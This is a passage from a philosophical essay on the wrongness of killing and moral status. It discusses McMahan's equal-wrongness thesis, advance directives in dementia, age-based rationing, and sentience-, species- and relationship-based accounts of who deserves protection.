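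Marquis had a simpler defence available. He claimed only that losing a valuable future is enough to make a killing wrong, so a killing could also be wrong for other reasons. He even mentioned that some people in nursing homes may lack a valuable future and that killing them may still be wrong. His account therefore doesn't permit killing them, but like the weaker version of the intelligence test, it doesn't explain why killing them would be wrong.

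Di Nucci's broader reading again covers the man with the Schubert records, but a fortnight is still a very short future. If killing is wrong because of what the victim loses, it should be less wrong when he loses less. Marquis could say that any valuable future, however short, makes killing fully wrong. He would then have to explain why the size of the loss makes no difference, when it seemed to be what made killing wrong.

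### Young and Old

In *Killing and Equality*, McMahan (1995) imagines two soldiers in a massacre. One shoots Young, a 20-year-old villager, and the other shoots Old, who is 90 and might have died within weeks anyway. Young loses decades more life than Old, but most people think the two killings are equally wrong. This judgment, the equal wrongness thesis, conflicts with any view on which killing is more wrong the more the victim loses.

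Karhu's *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong* opens with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that most people consider the murder of "a depressive handicapped octogenarian misanthrope" as heinous as any other. The law also treats such a killing much like any other, as it did the killing of Richard Parker, who was probably close to death anyway.

McMahan considers several ways in which our reaction to the two soldiers could be mistaken. Perhaps we are judging the soldiers, who seem equally wicked, and not what they did. A thief who takes an object he wrongly believes to be worth $1,000 is as bad a man as one who takes an object that is worth that much, though he does less damage. To test this, McMahan changes the story so that the soldier who shoots Young enjoys it, while the one who shoots Old is horrified and does it only because he fears his comrades' ridicule. The reluctant soldier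 is now the better man, but McMahan still finds the killings equally wrong.

Or perhaps killing a man with a few weeks to live seems as wrong as killing someone with much longer to live because both crimes are so terrible that we overlook the difference. In the 1970s some commentators said their view of the Khmer Rouge would be the same whether the regime had killed 100,000 people or two million. But if the wrongness of killing depended on how much the victim lost, killing the dying man would not be a terrible crime, and the difference would be too large to overlook.

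A more tempting argument is that if we could stop only one of the soldiers, we ought to save Young, so killing Young must be worse. McMahan replies that we prevent killings mainly for the sake of the victims, not to reduce wrongdoing. Suppose we could either stop a terrorist from blowing up fifty people or prevent an accidental gas explosion that would kill fifty others and injure a few more. It would be reasonable to prevent the gas explosion, even though it involves no wrongdoing.

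McMahan therefore separates the harm of death, which depends on how good the rest of the victim's life would have been, from the wrong of killing, which depends on the victim's worth as a person. That worth doesn't shrink when the victim has fewer years left. The theologian Paul Ramsey had tried to defend equality by claiming that death is no more a tragedy at one time than another. It is much easier to believe that Young's death is the greater tragedy and that the soldiers wronged both men equally than to accept Ramsey's claim.

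In other cases, an act can wrong someone without harming him. A surgeon who removes a patient's appendix without asking, while repairing his hernia, may do him no harm but still wrongs him. But this doesn't explain why the size of the harm should make no difference when the harm is death. Torturing a villager for an hour is worse than hurting him for ten minutes, though both acts show a lack of respect for him.

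The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen found an even closer comparison. Making someone unconscious for a year is clearly worse than doing so for a day, because she misses more of her life. Killing her also takes away conscious life. If drugging her is worse when she loses forty years than when she loses one, it is hard to see why the same wouldn't be true of killing her. One could answer that a woman in a coma still exists and a dead woman doesn't, but that difference is the same whether she would have lived for another year or another forty.

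McMahan suggested that destroying a person against her will is such an extreme failure of respect that it displaces every other consideration, but he admitted that he couldn't explain why. In his later article on human equality, he added the case of a man who is certain to die within a minute, or perhaps an hour, whatever anyone does. Killing him to save another innocent person seems less wrong than it would if he had years to live. A defender of equal wrongness can say that killing him would then not be wrong at all, and that the thesis compares only wrongful killings. But this concedes that how long someone has left to live can help determine whether we may kill him. *Killing, wrongness, and equality* accepts a conclusion of this kind and argues that whether we may kill an innocent person who threatens nobody depends on the person's age.

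A less drastic view is that killing any person is a very serious failure of respect, and that the harm makes some killings even worse. McMahan rejects this view because it implies that killing Young is worse than killing Old, but that is a minor drawback. The argument from the old and the dying requires only that killing Old would be seriously wrong, not that it would be just as wrong as killing anyone else. Many people feel that murdering a child is worse than murdering a pensioner without concluding that pensioners may be killed.

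### An invented calculation

McMahan measures a being's stake in staying alive by how good its future life would be and how closely its present mind would be connected with its later mind through memories, intentions and character. A man who next year will remember today's conversations and still care about the same things is strongly connected with that future, while a newborn's connection with her future is very weak. McMahan calls the result a time-relative interest, and uses it to explain why a newborn's death seems less bad for her than a ten-year-old's death is for him, although she loses more years. In his first account, he discounted the loss further if the being had no desire for that future.

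The table expresses this idea as a multiplication. All the numbers are invented, and McMahan offers no such formula. A good year of adult life and a complete mental connection with the future each have a value of 1.

| Being | Years left | Value per year | Mental connection | Interest in living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25-year-old | 55 | 1 | 0.9 | 49.5 |
| Lucid 80-year-old | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Lucid dying patient | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
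| Dog | 8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Person with advanced dementia | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The 25-year-old has a slightly weaker connection than the 80-year-old because people change more between 25 and 80 than between 80 and 88, but the difference in years has a much larger effect. If the wrongness of killing were proportional to the last column, killing one 25-year-old would be as bad as killing 99 dying patients.

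The dying patient scores slightly higher than the dog. If her doctor revised the prognosis from six months to five, her score would fall to about 0.42, below the dog's. But nobody thinks that a revised prognosis could make it worse to kill a dog than to kill her.

The woman's score may be too low. A woman who uses her last months to make peace with her brother may get more out of them than most people do from an ordinary year. McMahan also notes that death can make earlier efforts pointless, so a woman who dies before finishing her book may lose some of the value of the years she spent on it. If we tripled the value of her time for such reasons, her score would rise to 1.5, which is well above one dog's but still below four dogs' combined.

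McMahan finds it plausible that no number of stray dogs would be enough to make us save them instead of Old, even if Old had only a very short time to live. But he thinks that if we could spare either Old or some dogs the same amount of pain, we ought to help the dogs even if there were only a few. So a view that simply multiplied all human interests by some large number would not match his judgements. There seems to be something special about ending a person's life, so he adds to the weighing of interests a requirement of respect for persons, which killing the dying patient violates whatever her score.

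Adding respect may do nothing to protect the person with advanced dementia. She needs it most, because she comes last in the table even though each of her years is given a higher value than the dog's. But McMahan reserves respect for beings above a threshold of self-awareness and reason, and he includes people with severe dementia among the human beings who lack the capacities that supposedly make us one another's equals. If respect depends on what someone's mind can do now, the only reason not to kill her, for her own sake, is her interest in continuing to live, which the table puts at 0.4.

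### How common dementia is

Dementia comes up often in this debate, but only a minority of old people have it. In 2022 Jennifer Manly and colleagues published the results of memory and reasoning tests on a representative sample of about 3,500 Americans aged 65 or over. About 10 per cent had dementia, with the rate rising from 3 per cent of those in their late sixties to 35 per cent of those aged 90 or more. Roughly two-thirds of the oldest group did not have dementia, though some of them had milder difficulties.

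The Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, gave similar estimates in 2025 for dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause:

| Age | Share with Alzheimer's dementia |
|---|---|
| 65 to 74 | 5.1% |
| 75 to 84 | 13.2% |
| 85 and over | 33.4% |

Most people with Alzheimer's dementia are not at the advanced stage. In 2021 researchers using data from a long-running study in Framingham, Massachusetts, estimated that about half had a mild form and about a fifth a severe one. If the same proportions held among people over 85, around one in sixteen people of that age would have severe Alzheimer's dementia. The true figure may well be higher, and other diseases also cause dementia, but a test that excludes people with advanced dementia does not exclude people simply for being old. A woman with mild dementia may forget what she had for lunch but still know that she doesn't want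 anyone to kill her.

### Whether protection outlasts the mind

A man with advanced dementia was once a person by anyone's standard. It has been hard to say why he should keep the status he had then, though it is natural to think he does. McMahan mentions one reason in a footnote. We seem able to wrong the dead, for example by breaking a promise we made to a friend who has since died. She no longer has any capacities, but her claim to have us keep the promise has apparently survived. If a claim can survive its owner's death, it could also survive the loss of her ability to reason.

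This is a good argument that the man with dementia keeps some protection, but it may not be a right to stay alive. What we owe the dead depends largely on what they wanted. A son who scatters his mother's ashes at sea wrongs her if she asked for a grave beside her husband, but honours her if she asked him to do it. If the man's protection is of the same kind, it should depend on his earlier wishes. Killing him would betray him if he had wanted to go on living in any condition, but perhaps not if he had asked to die once he no longer knew his children.

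Dworkin defended the authority of earlier wishes in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished experiential interests, which are in enjoying oneself and avoiding discomfort, from critical interests, which are in living a life one thinks is good, for instance by raising one's children well or never becoming dependent on others. A person can have a critical interest in something that will never give her any pleasure, such as her children's success after her death.

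Dworkin's example was Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease, whom a medical student had visited regularly and described in a medical journal. She read mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump around from day to day, and painted the same picture over and over. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked what we should do if Margo had signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's, or even asking to be killed.

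Dworkin thought that respect for Margo's autonomy would favour following the document. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions, and only the earlier Margo could form a view of her life as a whole. He admitted that we might have other reasons to refuse, since it could seem unforgivable to let a woman die who so obviously enjoyed being alive. But he thought that refusing would override her autonomy.

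Dworkin's view gives people with dementia more protection than the table suggests. Margo still has a stake in how her whole life goes, so killing her against her earlier wishes would do her much more harm than the loss of her remaining afternoons of painting. But this stake, which Dworkin calls a critical interest, can also count in favour of letting her die.

Rebecca Dresser, an American legal scholar, replied in 1995 that Dworkin gave the earlier Margo too much power. People who sign such documents usually know little about what living with dementia would be like for them, and may expect it to be worse than it would be. A competent patient who finds life in a wheelchair better than she expected can cancel her instructions, but Margo can't. Dresser also doubted that most people live by the kind of considered plan Dworkin had in mind, since many take life one day at a time. Some philosophers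 would also question whether a woman with so few mental links to the earlier Margo is still the same person. Dresser concluded that the law should protect the patient as she is now.

Dresser seems right about Margo. It is hard to look at a woman happily eating a sandwich and think we owe it to her to withhold her antibiotics. It would be harder still to kill her. But Dresser's objections have less force when a patient is distressed most of the time, or no longer seems to enjoy anything. Her earlier wishes then conflict with little that she now cares about, and they may be the best guide anyone has.

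A Dutch case came close to Dworkin's example. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, who had earlier written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a nursing home for people with dementia. She had since given mixed answers when people asked if she wanted to die. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and when she started to get up during the procedure, her relatives held her while the doctor finished. A court acquitted the doctor of murder in 2019, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may act on an earlier written request from a patient who can no longer express her wishes. One can accept that principle and still find it disturbing to hold someone down because of a document she can't remember. She may not have understood what was happening, in which case her getting up was no evidence that she had changed her mind, but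 she could no longer give better evidence of what she wanted.

Dworkin and Dresser both assumed that a patient like Margo can no longer form any interests except experiential ones. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenged this in 1999, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even if they can't remember their past or plan their future. Valuing something is more than wanting it. Someone who values honesty would think it a mistake to stop caring about it and would feel ashamed of lying, whereas someone who wants a cigarette might be glad to lose the desire.

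One of Jaworska's examples was a former scientist with Alzheimer's disease whom the psychologist Steven Sabat had studied. The man had little interest in the games at his day centre, but was keen to help with Sabat's research because he considered it proper scientific work. He could value the research without remembering his whole career. Jaworska concluded that patients like him retain a capacity for autonomy, and that carers should help them act on their values when they can no longer work out how to do so themselves. On this view, we have to ask what such a patient values now before consulting any document from his past.

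If the ability to value something confers full moral status, many people whom Fletcher or the Alabama criteria would have excluded have that status. On a threshold view, they need not value things often or well. In a later article, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska argued that the capacity to care about someone or something, which she distinguishes from wanting things, is sufficient for full moral status. A man who can't put on his coat but gets upset when his wife cries could therefore qualify. Jaworska left open whether the capacity to care is also necessary.

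In the last stage of dementia, some patients no longer seem to care about anyone. Carers can be wrong about this, but some patients have probably lost the capacity to care, and Jaworska's argument doesn't apply to them. If they have full moral status, it must come from something other than their current mental abilities, such as their past.

### Saving the young first

Even people who think it equally wrong to kill Young and Old would usually save Young if they could save only one. One justification is the fair innings argument, which holds that everyone should have the chance to live a normal span, perhaps 70 years. Someone who dies at 20 has missed most of that span, while a man of 90 has already exceeded it. The argument depends on how long each patient has lived, not on how many years they have left. If a treatment would give ten more years to either a woman of 40 or a woman of 75, the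 argument favours the younger woman because she has had fewer years.

In *The Value of Life* (1985), the British philosopher John Harris saw the appeal of the fair innings argument but made a strong case against it. He argued that anyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the rest of her life, and that this can matter as much to her at 70 as at 17. The British health economist Alan Williams was more sympathetic. In 1997, when he was about 70 himself, he argued that people who have had a fair innings should accept some sacrifice for the sake of those who haven't.

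Andre and Velasquez's *Aged-Based Health Care Rationing* reviews an American version of this debate. Daniel Callahan proposed in *Setting Limits* that the government stop paying to extend the lives of people beyond the age of 70 or 80, but keep paying for care that relieves their pain. His supporters argued that by this age people have lived out a natural life span and achieved most of what life offers. They also denied that the rule was unjust. Everyone grows older, they argued, so a policy that treats the young and the old differently will treat each person the same over a lifetime.

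The best answer to critics who compare age limits with discrimination by race or sex is that a limit favours everyone while they are young, whereas a hospital that always put men first would never favour a woman. The answer works less well when a country first introduces such a limit, because people who are already 80 would be subject to it without ever having benefited from it.

Andre and Velasquez also set out the case against age limits. Age alone is a poor guide to whether a treatment will work, and some people's greatest achievements come after 80. Under age limits, younger people would dread growing old, and old people would feel abandoned. A government also might not spend the savings on the young. Most of these are good objections to a fixed cut-off for public funding. The point about prognosis is less relevant to the fair innings argument, which doesn't claim that the old respond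 badly to treatment. The objection that age limits treat old lives as less valuable overlooks another reason for the limits, which is that the old have already had more years of life, something everyone values.

A rule based on age can still get individual cases wrong. A man of 72 who spent thirty years in prison for a crime he didn't commit has not had much of an innings, and a man of 50 who has done everything he wanted may have had a better one. Doctors can't investigate each patient's life, and the record of the Seattle committee suggests that they shouldn't try, so any workable rule will treat some people unfairly by its own standard.

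In 2009 Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel combined age with other considerations in what they called the complete lives system. It gives priority to younger people who have not yet lived a complete life, but priority also depends on prognosis, the number of lives that doctors can save, and, in public health emergencies, whether someone is needed to save others. Lotteries decide between patients who are otherwise roughly equal. People between about 15 and 40 get the best chances, ahead of infants as well as the old, partly because adolescents have received years of education and care that would be wasted if they died.

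This last reason is hard to reconcile with the others. The parents of a sick baby might answer that she has had even less life than a teenager, so she should come first under the fair innings argument. Ranking her lower because people have invested less in her comes close to measuring a child's value by that investment. Defenders of the system could point instead to the teenager's plans and his awareness of what he would lose, which would bring their view closer to McMahan's account of time-relative interests. Another complaint is that the system includes several principles but no exact method for weighing them, so two hospitals could both follow it and choose different patients.

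None of these schemes implies that we may kill the old. McMahan describes a runaway train that will kill hundreds of people unless a bystander diverts it onto one of two side tracks. Young is trapped on one and Old on the other. Most people think the bystander may divert the train, and McMahan finds it plausible that she should then send it towards Old, who would lose less. But he notes that many liberals think she should toss a coin to give both an equal chance.

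On McMahan's view, the difference in harm matters because the bystander is already justified in killing one of them. The soldiers in the village have no such justification, so the fact that Old had little time left doesn't make shooting him less wrong. McMahan says something similar about unequal lives. If two men of the same age are on the tracks, and one has had a much worse life through no fault of his own, fairness gives the bystander a reason to spare him. But fairness doesn't make a soldier's murder of the luckier man less wrong.

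A critic can still ask why the difference in harm should matter on the tracks and not in the village. One answer is that somebody will die whatever the bystander does, so she needs a way to compare what each man would lose. The soldier doesn't need one, because nobody has to die if he lowers his gun. Similarly, a housing officer with one empty flat may give it to a family with small children instead of a widower, but she may not evict the widower from his own flat to make room for them.

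The widower's low place in the queue is also no reason to leave him on the street once there are flats for everyone. McMahan thinks that a soldier who wantonly let Old die, when he could easily have saved him, would act as wrongly as if he had let Young die. Putting the young first is defensible only when there isn't enough for everyone, so a hospital with two free ventilators has no excuse for refusing one to the man of 90.

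## Other grounds for protection: sentience, humanity and relationships

The woman with advanced dementia is a hard case for any view based only on a person's abilities or how long she has left to live. She still enjoys her lunch, she is a human being, and she may be somebody's mother. Some philosophers think one of these facts is enough to protect her, however much of her memory and reason she has lost.

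### Sentience

The simplest of these views, which DeGrazia shares, is that all and only sentient beings have moral status. Jones, in *Animal Cognition and Moral Status*, calls this the sentientist account and credits Peter Singer with its most influential form. On this account, all six human beings in the table of eight cases have moral status. We owe it to the newborn herself not to hurt her, even if her parents don't care. The unresponsive patient counts because he may be frightened or in pain, whether or not anyone can tell. The pig also counts, but the chatbot doesn't unless it feels something, and fluent talk is poor evidence of feeling.

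However, sentience explains much better why we must not hurt these beings than why we must not kill them. Pain is bad for a pig because of how it feels, but a painless death doesn't feel like anything. Killing a pig painlessly is wrong for the pig's own sake only if a being can have an interest in staying alive without ever having thought about death. Bentham denied this in the same footnote where he made suffering the test for how we should treat animals.

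Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, argues that every sentient being has this stake. Animals evolved the ability to feel pain because it helped them survive, so he regards sentience as a means to staying alive. He thinks it makes no sense to say that a sentient being has no interest in staying alive. But a being doesn't necessarily have an interest in what its traits evolved to achieve. Sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, but a couple who feel it and don't want children have no interest in having them.

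Francione also mentions people with transient global amnesia, who temporarily lose much of their memory. Such a person may live almost entirely in the present, but nobody doubts that she has an interest in going on living. This is a better argument, though she, unlike a pig, will soon recover her old plans.

The deprivation account can also extend the case against causing pain to a case against killing. The American philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued in 2011 that if we have strong reasons not to cause animals pain, we also have strong reasons not to kill them, since both harm them. Most people already accept something like this when a vet operates on a young dog. The operation hurts, and it would be cruel if the extra years were worth nothing to the dog.

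This gives us a reason not to kill any being with good experiences ahead of it, but the protection is not yet very strong or equal. If the reason depends on how much good life the being would lose, a dying patient again has little protection. Larger gains might also outweigh the reason. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom Caviola (2020) quotes, thought it would be permissible to kill one chicken to save five, but few people would say this about patients.

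Francione avoids both problems by giving every sentient being the same basic right not to be anyone's property. We would then have to stop farming animals and experimenting on them. Many people will object that this treats a pig as the equal of a newborn. Some defenders of sentience reply that the newborn usually has more to lose, as the woman in the fire has more to lose than the rabbit. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply doesn't cover a baby with a disease that will kill her before her mind develops. She may lose no more than a dog would. If killing her is still much worse, something besides sentience must explain why.

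Francione could answer that killing the dog is just as bad and that we have got used to thinking otherwise. The argument from the old and the dying does not count against his view, because he protects every human being in the table. The objection rests entirely on what most people believe about animals.

### Subjects of a life

Tom Regan thought utilitarians treated animals and people like cups, valuing only the sweet or bitter liquid inside. He wanted to value the cup. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that an individual has inherent value, which doesn't depend on its use to anyone, if it is what he called the subject of a life. Jones quotes his conditions, which require an individual to have:

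- beliefs and desires
- perception, memory and a sense of the future, including its own
- an emotional life, with feelings of pleasure and pain
- preferences and an interest in its own welfare
- the ability to act in pursuit of its desires and goals
- an identity over time, both mental and physical
- a life that goes well or badly for it, whatever others think of it.

Regan held that all subjects of a life have equal inherent value, so Clara has no more than Ben, and neither has more than an adult pig. He inferred that each has a right to respectful treatment, and that benefits to others can't normally override this right. He would not let a ranger cull deer to protect a forest.

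The retired woman, the woman with cancer and the unresponsive patient clearly meet the conditions. The newborn probably has no sense of her own future, and the people with advanced dementia and profound disability may not have one either. Regan was confident only that mentally normal mammals aged a year or more qualify, which would exclude most farmed pigs, since farmers usually send them to slaughter at about six months. But he offered the conditions as sufficient, not necessary, and thought we should give babies and young animals the benefit of the doubt. This is sensible advice, but it makes the newborn's protection depend on our uncertainty about her.

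Regan's best-known example is a bigger problem for his view. Four normal adults and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four, and all will die unless one goes overboard. Regan said it should be the dog. He thought death harms an individual by taking away opportunities for satisfaction, and that any of the four people would lose more of these than the dog would. He added that the answer would be the same if the choice were between one person and a million dogs.

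Critics found this hard to square with equal inherent value. Regan replied that equal value doesn't make every death an equal harm. His reply resembles McMahan's view that killing Young and killing Old are equally wrong, although a bystander may steer the runaway train towards Old. Regan's conclusion about the million dogs also follows from his general view that many small losses can't add up to outweigh a larger one. He would similarly not let one person die to spare a million people a broken leg.

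But suppose one of the four people in the lifeboat has advanced dementia. By Regan's measure, a healthy young dog might lose more by dying than she would, and the others should then throw her overboard. Specifying "normal" adults avoids this case but doesn't solve it. The problem is limited to emergencies, though. Regan denied that the lifeboat case justifies experiments on animals, because a laboratory animal isn't in danger until the researcher puts it there. If the woman is a subject of a life, he can object in the same way to killing her outside an emergency.

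### Being human

Many people would say that the woman stays in the boat because she is human. In its simplest form, this view holds that belonging to the species *Homo sapiens* is enough for full moral status. It protects all six humans in the table, and even babies with anencephaly, who will never be conscious. Any protection for the pig or the chatbot would have to be justified on other grounds.

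Being human can't be necessary for this status. Jones gives the example of Sarek, a *Star Trek* character from the planet Vulcan who is as thoughtful as any human. It would be absurd to say that he doesn't matter. Being human could still be sufficient, but then we need to know why. Biologists define species by things like ancestry or the ability to interbreed, and it is hard to see what these have to do with killing. Some religious people would answer that every human being has a soul. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, replies that they would have to explain how we know that animals lack one, when souls first appeared in evolution, and what happens to an embryo's soul when the embryo splits into twins.

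A more careful version appeals to what human beings are normally like. In a 1986 defense of experiments on animals, the American philosopher Carl Cohen wrote that people whose disabilities prevent them from reasoning morally remain members of the moral community, because "the issue is one of kind". The legal philosopher John Finnis holds that to be a person is to belong to a kind of being with a rational nature. The contractualist T. M. Scanlon says that we can wrong any being of a kind that is normally capable of holding attitudes for reasons.

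This version applies the same test to every species. If Sarek had a brother with a profound disability, the brother would have full moral status because he, like a disabled human being, belongs to a kind whose members normally reason and hold attitudes for reasons. A pig does not belong to such a kind. A chatbot would have to belong to one too, and people dispute whether any existing chatbots reason and hold attitudes for reasons.

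McMahan thinks the argument appeals to us because it raises some people's status, and he tests it with a case where it would do harm. In this case, all human beings are born with original sin and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, but for some unknown reason God has made one woman without it. She has never heard of Jesus. If God judged her by her kind, she would go to hell. Most people think a just God would consider whether she herself was sinful.

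Someone who thinks moral status depends on a being's kind could say that a person's group can justify generosity towards them without justifying harshness. A school can give every pupil a free lunch, including the rich ones, but shouldn't punish every pupil because most of them misbehaved. But Cohen and Finnis claimed that the disabled person already has this status, not that we should grant it out of generosity, and McMahan's example is a good reason to doubt that she can get it from abilities that other people have and she lacks.

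In McMahan's second example, scientists give some chimpanzees human-like minds, and these "Superchimps" breed until they outnumber the rest. The typical chimpanzee would then be rational. If moral status depended on what is typical of a species, an ordinary chimpanzee would gain full moral status without any change in itself, which is hard to believe.

Finnis could reject this result by saying that a thing's nature isn't a matter of statistics. An ordinary chimpanzee that can't do algebra has nothing wrong with it, even if many other chimpanzees can, while a woman who has lost her reason is ill. McMahan questions whether someone born with a profound disability is unfortunate if she has never had a capacity for anything more, since we don't pity a dog with similar abilities. But it would be strange to tell her parents that she isn't unfortunate, and if a drug could give her the power to reason,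 most people would think she had a claim to it that the dog lacked. Even so, this doesn't establish the claim about killing. A blind man may be entitled to treatment because he belongs to a kind that normally sees, but that doesn't entitle him to a driving licence.

### Genes for moral agency

The philosopher S. Matthew Liao tried to base rights on something in each human being rather than on the kind they belong to. In 2010 he proposed that a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the genes that enable it to develop into someone who can act morally. The genes have to be active and working together, but someone can have them without being a moral agent or having any prospect of becoming one.

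The newborn and the four people who once reasoned well, or still do, qualify. So do most people born with a profound disability, because Liao thinks their genes for moral agency are usually intact but something else has prevented them from having their normal effect. A pig presumably lacks these genes. A machine could qualify if it had something that worked in the same way, so Liao doesn't limit rights to humans. He claims only that the condition is sufficient, so a being that doesn't meet it could still have rights on other grounds.

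Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, imagines Betsy, a girl whom radiation has left conscious but unable ever to become a moral agent. Her doctors say that the damage spared the genes for moral agency, and her parents are relieved. Months later the doctors discover that they mixed up two children's results, and that Betsy is missing one of those genes. She can feel and understand just as much as the other child, yet only the other child has rights on Liao's ground. It is hard to believe that one missing gene could make that difference to a child's rights.

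Grau also describes a cabbage that has acquired the full set of working genes for moral agency, but is too damaged ever to feel or think. Liao seems committed to ranking it above a great ape. Grau argues that the genes are valuable only because they normally produce moral agency, as a recipe is valuable because of the meal. In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, Liao (2012) denies that these objections undermine his view. He has also suggested that a cabbage with those genes might no longer be a cabbage. Even if that's true, it doesn't explain why something that will never feel anything should come before an ape that does.

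### Which side are you on?

Grau advises Liao to stop looking for a special property and to favour human beings openly. Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, defended this position in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published posthumously in 2006. He granted that human beings may have no special importance to the universe, but added that the universe, unlike us, has no point of view from which anything could be important. Williams thought that someone's being human is a complete reason for helping her.

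Williams denied that favouring human beings makes us like racists. A racist who is challenged usually makes up claims about other races' intelligence or character, because even he can see that skin colour is not much of a reason. Williams thought "she's a human being" needs no such support. He imagined aliens who are wiser and fairer than we are, and who decide after careful study that the world would be better if they controlled or removed us. He thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?", though some philosophers might also ask whether the aliens were right.

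Most of us would side with humanity, but perhaps only because the aliens were about to kill innocent people. Victims may defend themselves whatever their species, and pigs that understood what a slaughterhouse was would be equally justified in breaking out. The example therefore supports Williams's view less than it seems to. He is also too kind to humans when he contrasts them with racists, since people have invented many claims about animals' minds to justify eating them.

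A deeper difficulty is that loyalty gives reasons only to those who share it. McMahan calls such reasons agent-relative. For example, a parent has a reason to favour her own child that a stranger doesn't have. If the woman with dementia had a special claim only on her fellow humans, a Martian would have to spare her out of consideration for the people attached to her, much as we spare someone's pet. But most of us think a Martian who killed her would wrong her. Williams could reply that only human beings are deciding what to do about her, so the Martian's reasons don't matter in practice. That is true, but the reply gives up the idea that she has moral status, which is supposed to give reasons to everyone.

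McMahan also doubts that belonging to the same species is the right kind of tie, because it is not as close as the tie between parent and child and doesn't depend on shared values. In those respects it is more like belonging to the same race, or to the animal kingdom. Defenders of Williams can say that "human" means much more to us than a biological category, which makes their view similar to that of philosophers who base protection on relationships.

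### Humans, chimpanzees and Atlans

Williams was also making a claim about how people think, and psychologists have tested a similar one. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six online studies, with 2,217 participants in total, on whether people favour humans because of their mental capacities or because they are human.

In one study, 250 Americans imagined that a human and a chimpanzee had the same fatal disease and that there was only enough medicine for one. The researchers described both as having either lower or higher mental capacities, all within the range of cognitively impaired humans. They told participants that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that all of them could suffer equally. In another study, 253 people considered more fanciful cases, including chimpanzees with normal human minds or better.

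A third study, with 559 people, tested whether an individual's kind matters. Some participants read about an imaginary extraterrestrial species, the Atlans, whose typical members were as intelligent as typical humans. Others read that typical Atlans had only basic minds, and a third group considered monkeys. In every group, individuals could be more or less intelligent than normal for their species. The table gives the percentage of participants who would put each individual first, with the last four rows averaging over several pairings.

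| Choice | Human first | No preference | Non-human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee, both with lower capacities | 77 | 20 | 2 |
| Human with lower capacities, chimpanzee with higher | 66 | 20 | 14 |
| Human, and a chimpanzee with a better mind, up to above human level | 53 | 18 | 29 |
| Human and Atlan, from a typically intelligent species | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Human and Atlan, from a species with typically basic minds | 60 | 32 | 8 |
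| Human and monkey | 85 | 8 | 6 |

Most people put the human first even when the chimpanzee had the better mind, so mental capacity can't have been their main reason. It still mattered, since support for the human fell as the chimpanzee became cleverer. It also mattered more for animals than for humans in the second study, where 62 per cent would save the cleverer of two chimpanzees but only 51 per cent would save the cleverer of two humans.

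The results for the Atlans don't fit Cohen's view. If people judged individuals by their kind, they should have treated Atlans from an intelligent species much better than the others, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Williams's view fits better with further studies, in which many participants thought that members of any species should put their own kind first, as loyalty would suggest, although some thought humans were simply worth more.

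The participants chose whom to rescue, not whom they may kill. But Caviola and colleagues mention earlier research in which people were also less willing to harm humans than animals, even when the humans had no mental capacities. Some participants may also have doubted the descriptions. The researchers excluded those who rated the chimpanzees' minds clearly below those of humans at the same level, and found the same pattern when they included everyone.

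None of this shows that people are right to favour humans. Caviola and Wilks (2025) report in *Becoming speciesist* that children in the United States and Spain were less likely than adults to put humans before monkeys, so the preference may be partly learned. But children also have to learn that slavery is wrong, so a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. The experiments do suggest that philosophers who base humans' special status on the human mind are not describing what most people believe.

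### Somebody's child

Each of us is some mother's child, and Eva Kittay thinks this is enough for full moral status. Her reply to McMahan suggests why strangers, as well as the mother, have obligations to the child. If a mother can't raise her child properly among people who regard the child as less than a person, anyone who respects her work has to treat the child as someone who matters.

Kittay's account covers all six human beings in the table, whatever their abilities. It excludes the chatbot, which has no mother. Because the pig does have a mother, Kittay has to say that being a human mother's child involves more than birth, and she can point to the years of care and the place in a family that usually come with it.

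Suppose, however, that a woman with a profound disability has lived in an institution since birth. Her parents abandoned her and have since died, and nobody visits. If being born to somebody is enough to pass Kittay's test, she passes, but the piglet seems to pass too. Protecting the woman also can't support her mother's work, because her mother did none. If the test requires actual care, both the piglet and the woman fail. Kittay would certainly want to protect her, and could say that every child deserves a mother's care, even a child who never gets it. That seems right, but then the woman deserves the care because she already matters.

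The British philosopher Stephen Mulhall describes a wider relationship. He thinks that to see someone as a human being is to see a fellow creature with whom we share a life of language and culture. Infants will come to share that life, and people with dementia once did. Others can't because of "the shocks and ills" that could have happened to any of us. This relationship includes the abandoned woman too, because she has suffered such a misfortune whether or not anyone visits her.

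McMahan replies that some animals share our lives more fully than some people can. He quotes George Pitcher, a philosopher who adopted two stray dogs, Lupa and Remus, and described them as surrogate children who loved him and his partner completely. If sharing a life is what matters, the dogs have a strong claim, and if misfortune can count instead, sharing a life isn't necessary. McMahan also notes that we can't suffer every human misfortune. He says he could never have had sickle-cell anaemia, an inherited disease, because he could not have had different parents, but it would be appalling to conclude that people who have it matter less to him.

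### Status that others give

In *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status*, Vehmas and Curtis (2017) try to explain how a relationship could give someone a claim on everybody, including people outside it. They compare a great painting with an atom-for-atom copy. Most people think the original is more valuable, even though it differs only in its relation to the artist. Yet a stranger who burned it would also be destroying something precious, because its value isn't only for the artist's friends.

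Their second example, a dead body, is closer to the subject. It can't think or feel, but treating it disrespectfully would be wrong, even on a desert island where nobody would find out. They infer that the body matters because of its relation to the person who died. If so, relationships can create duties for everyone.

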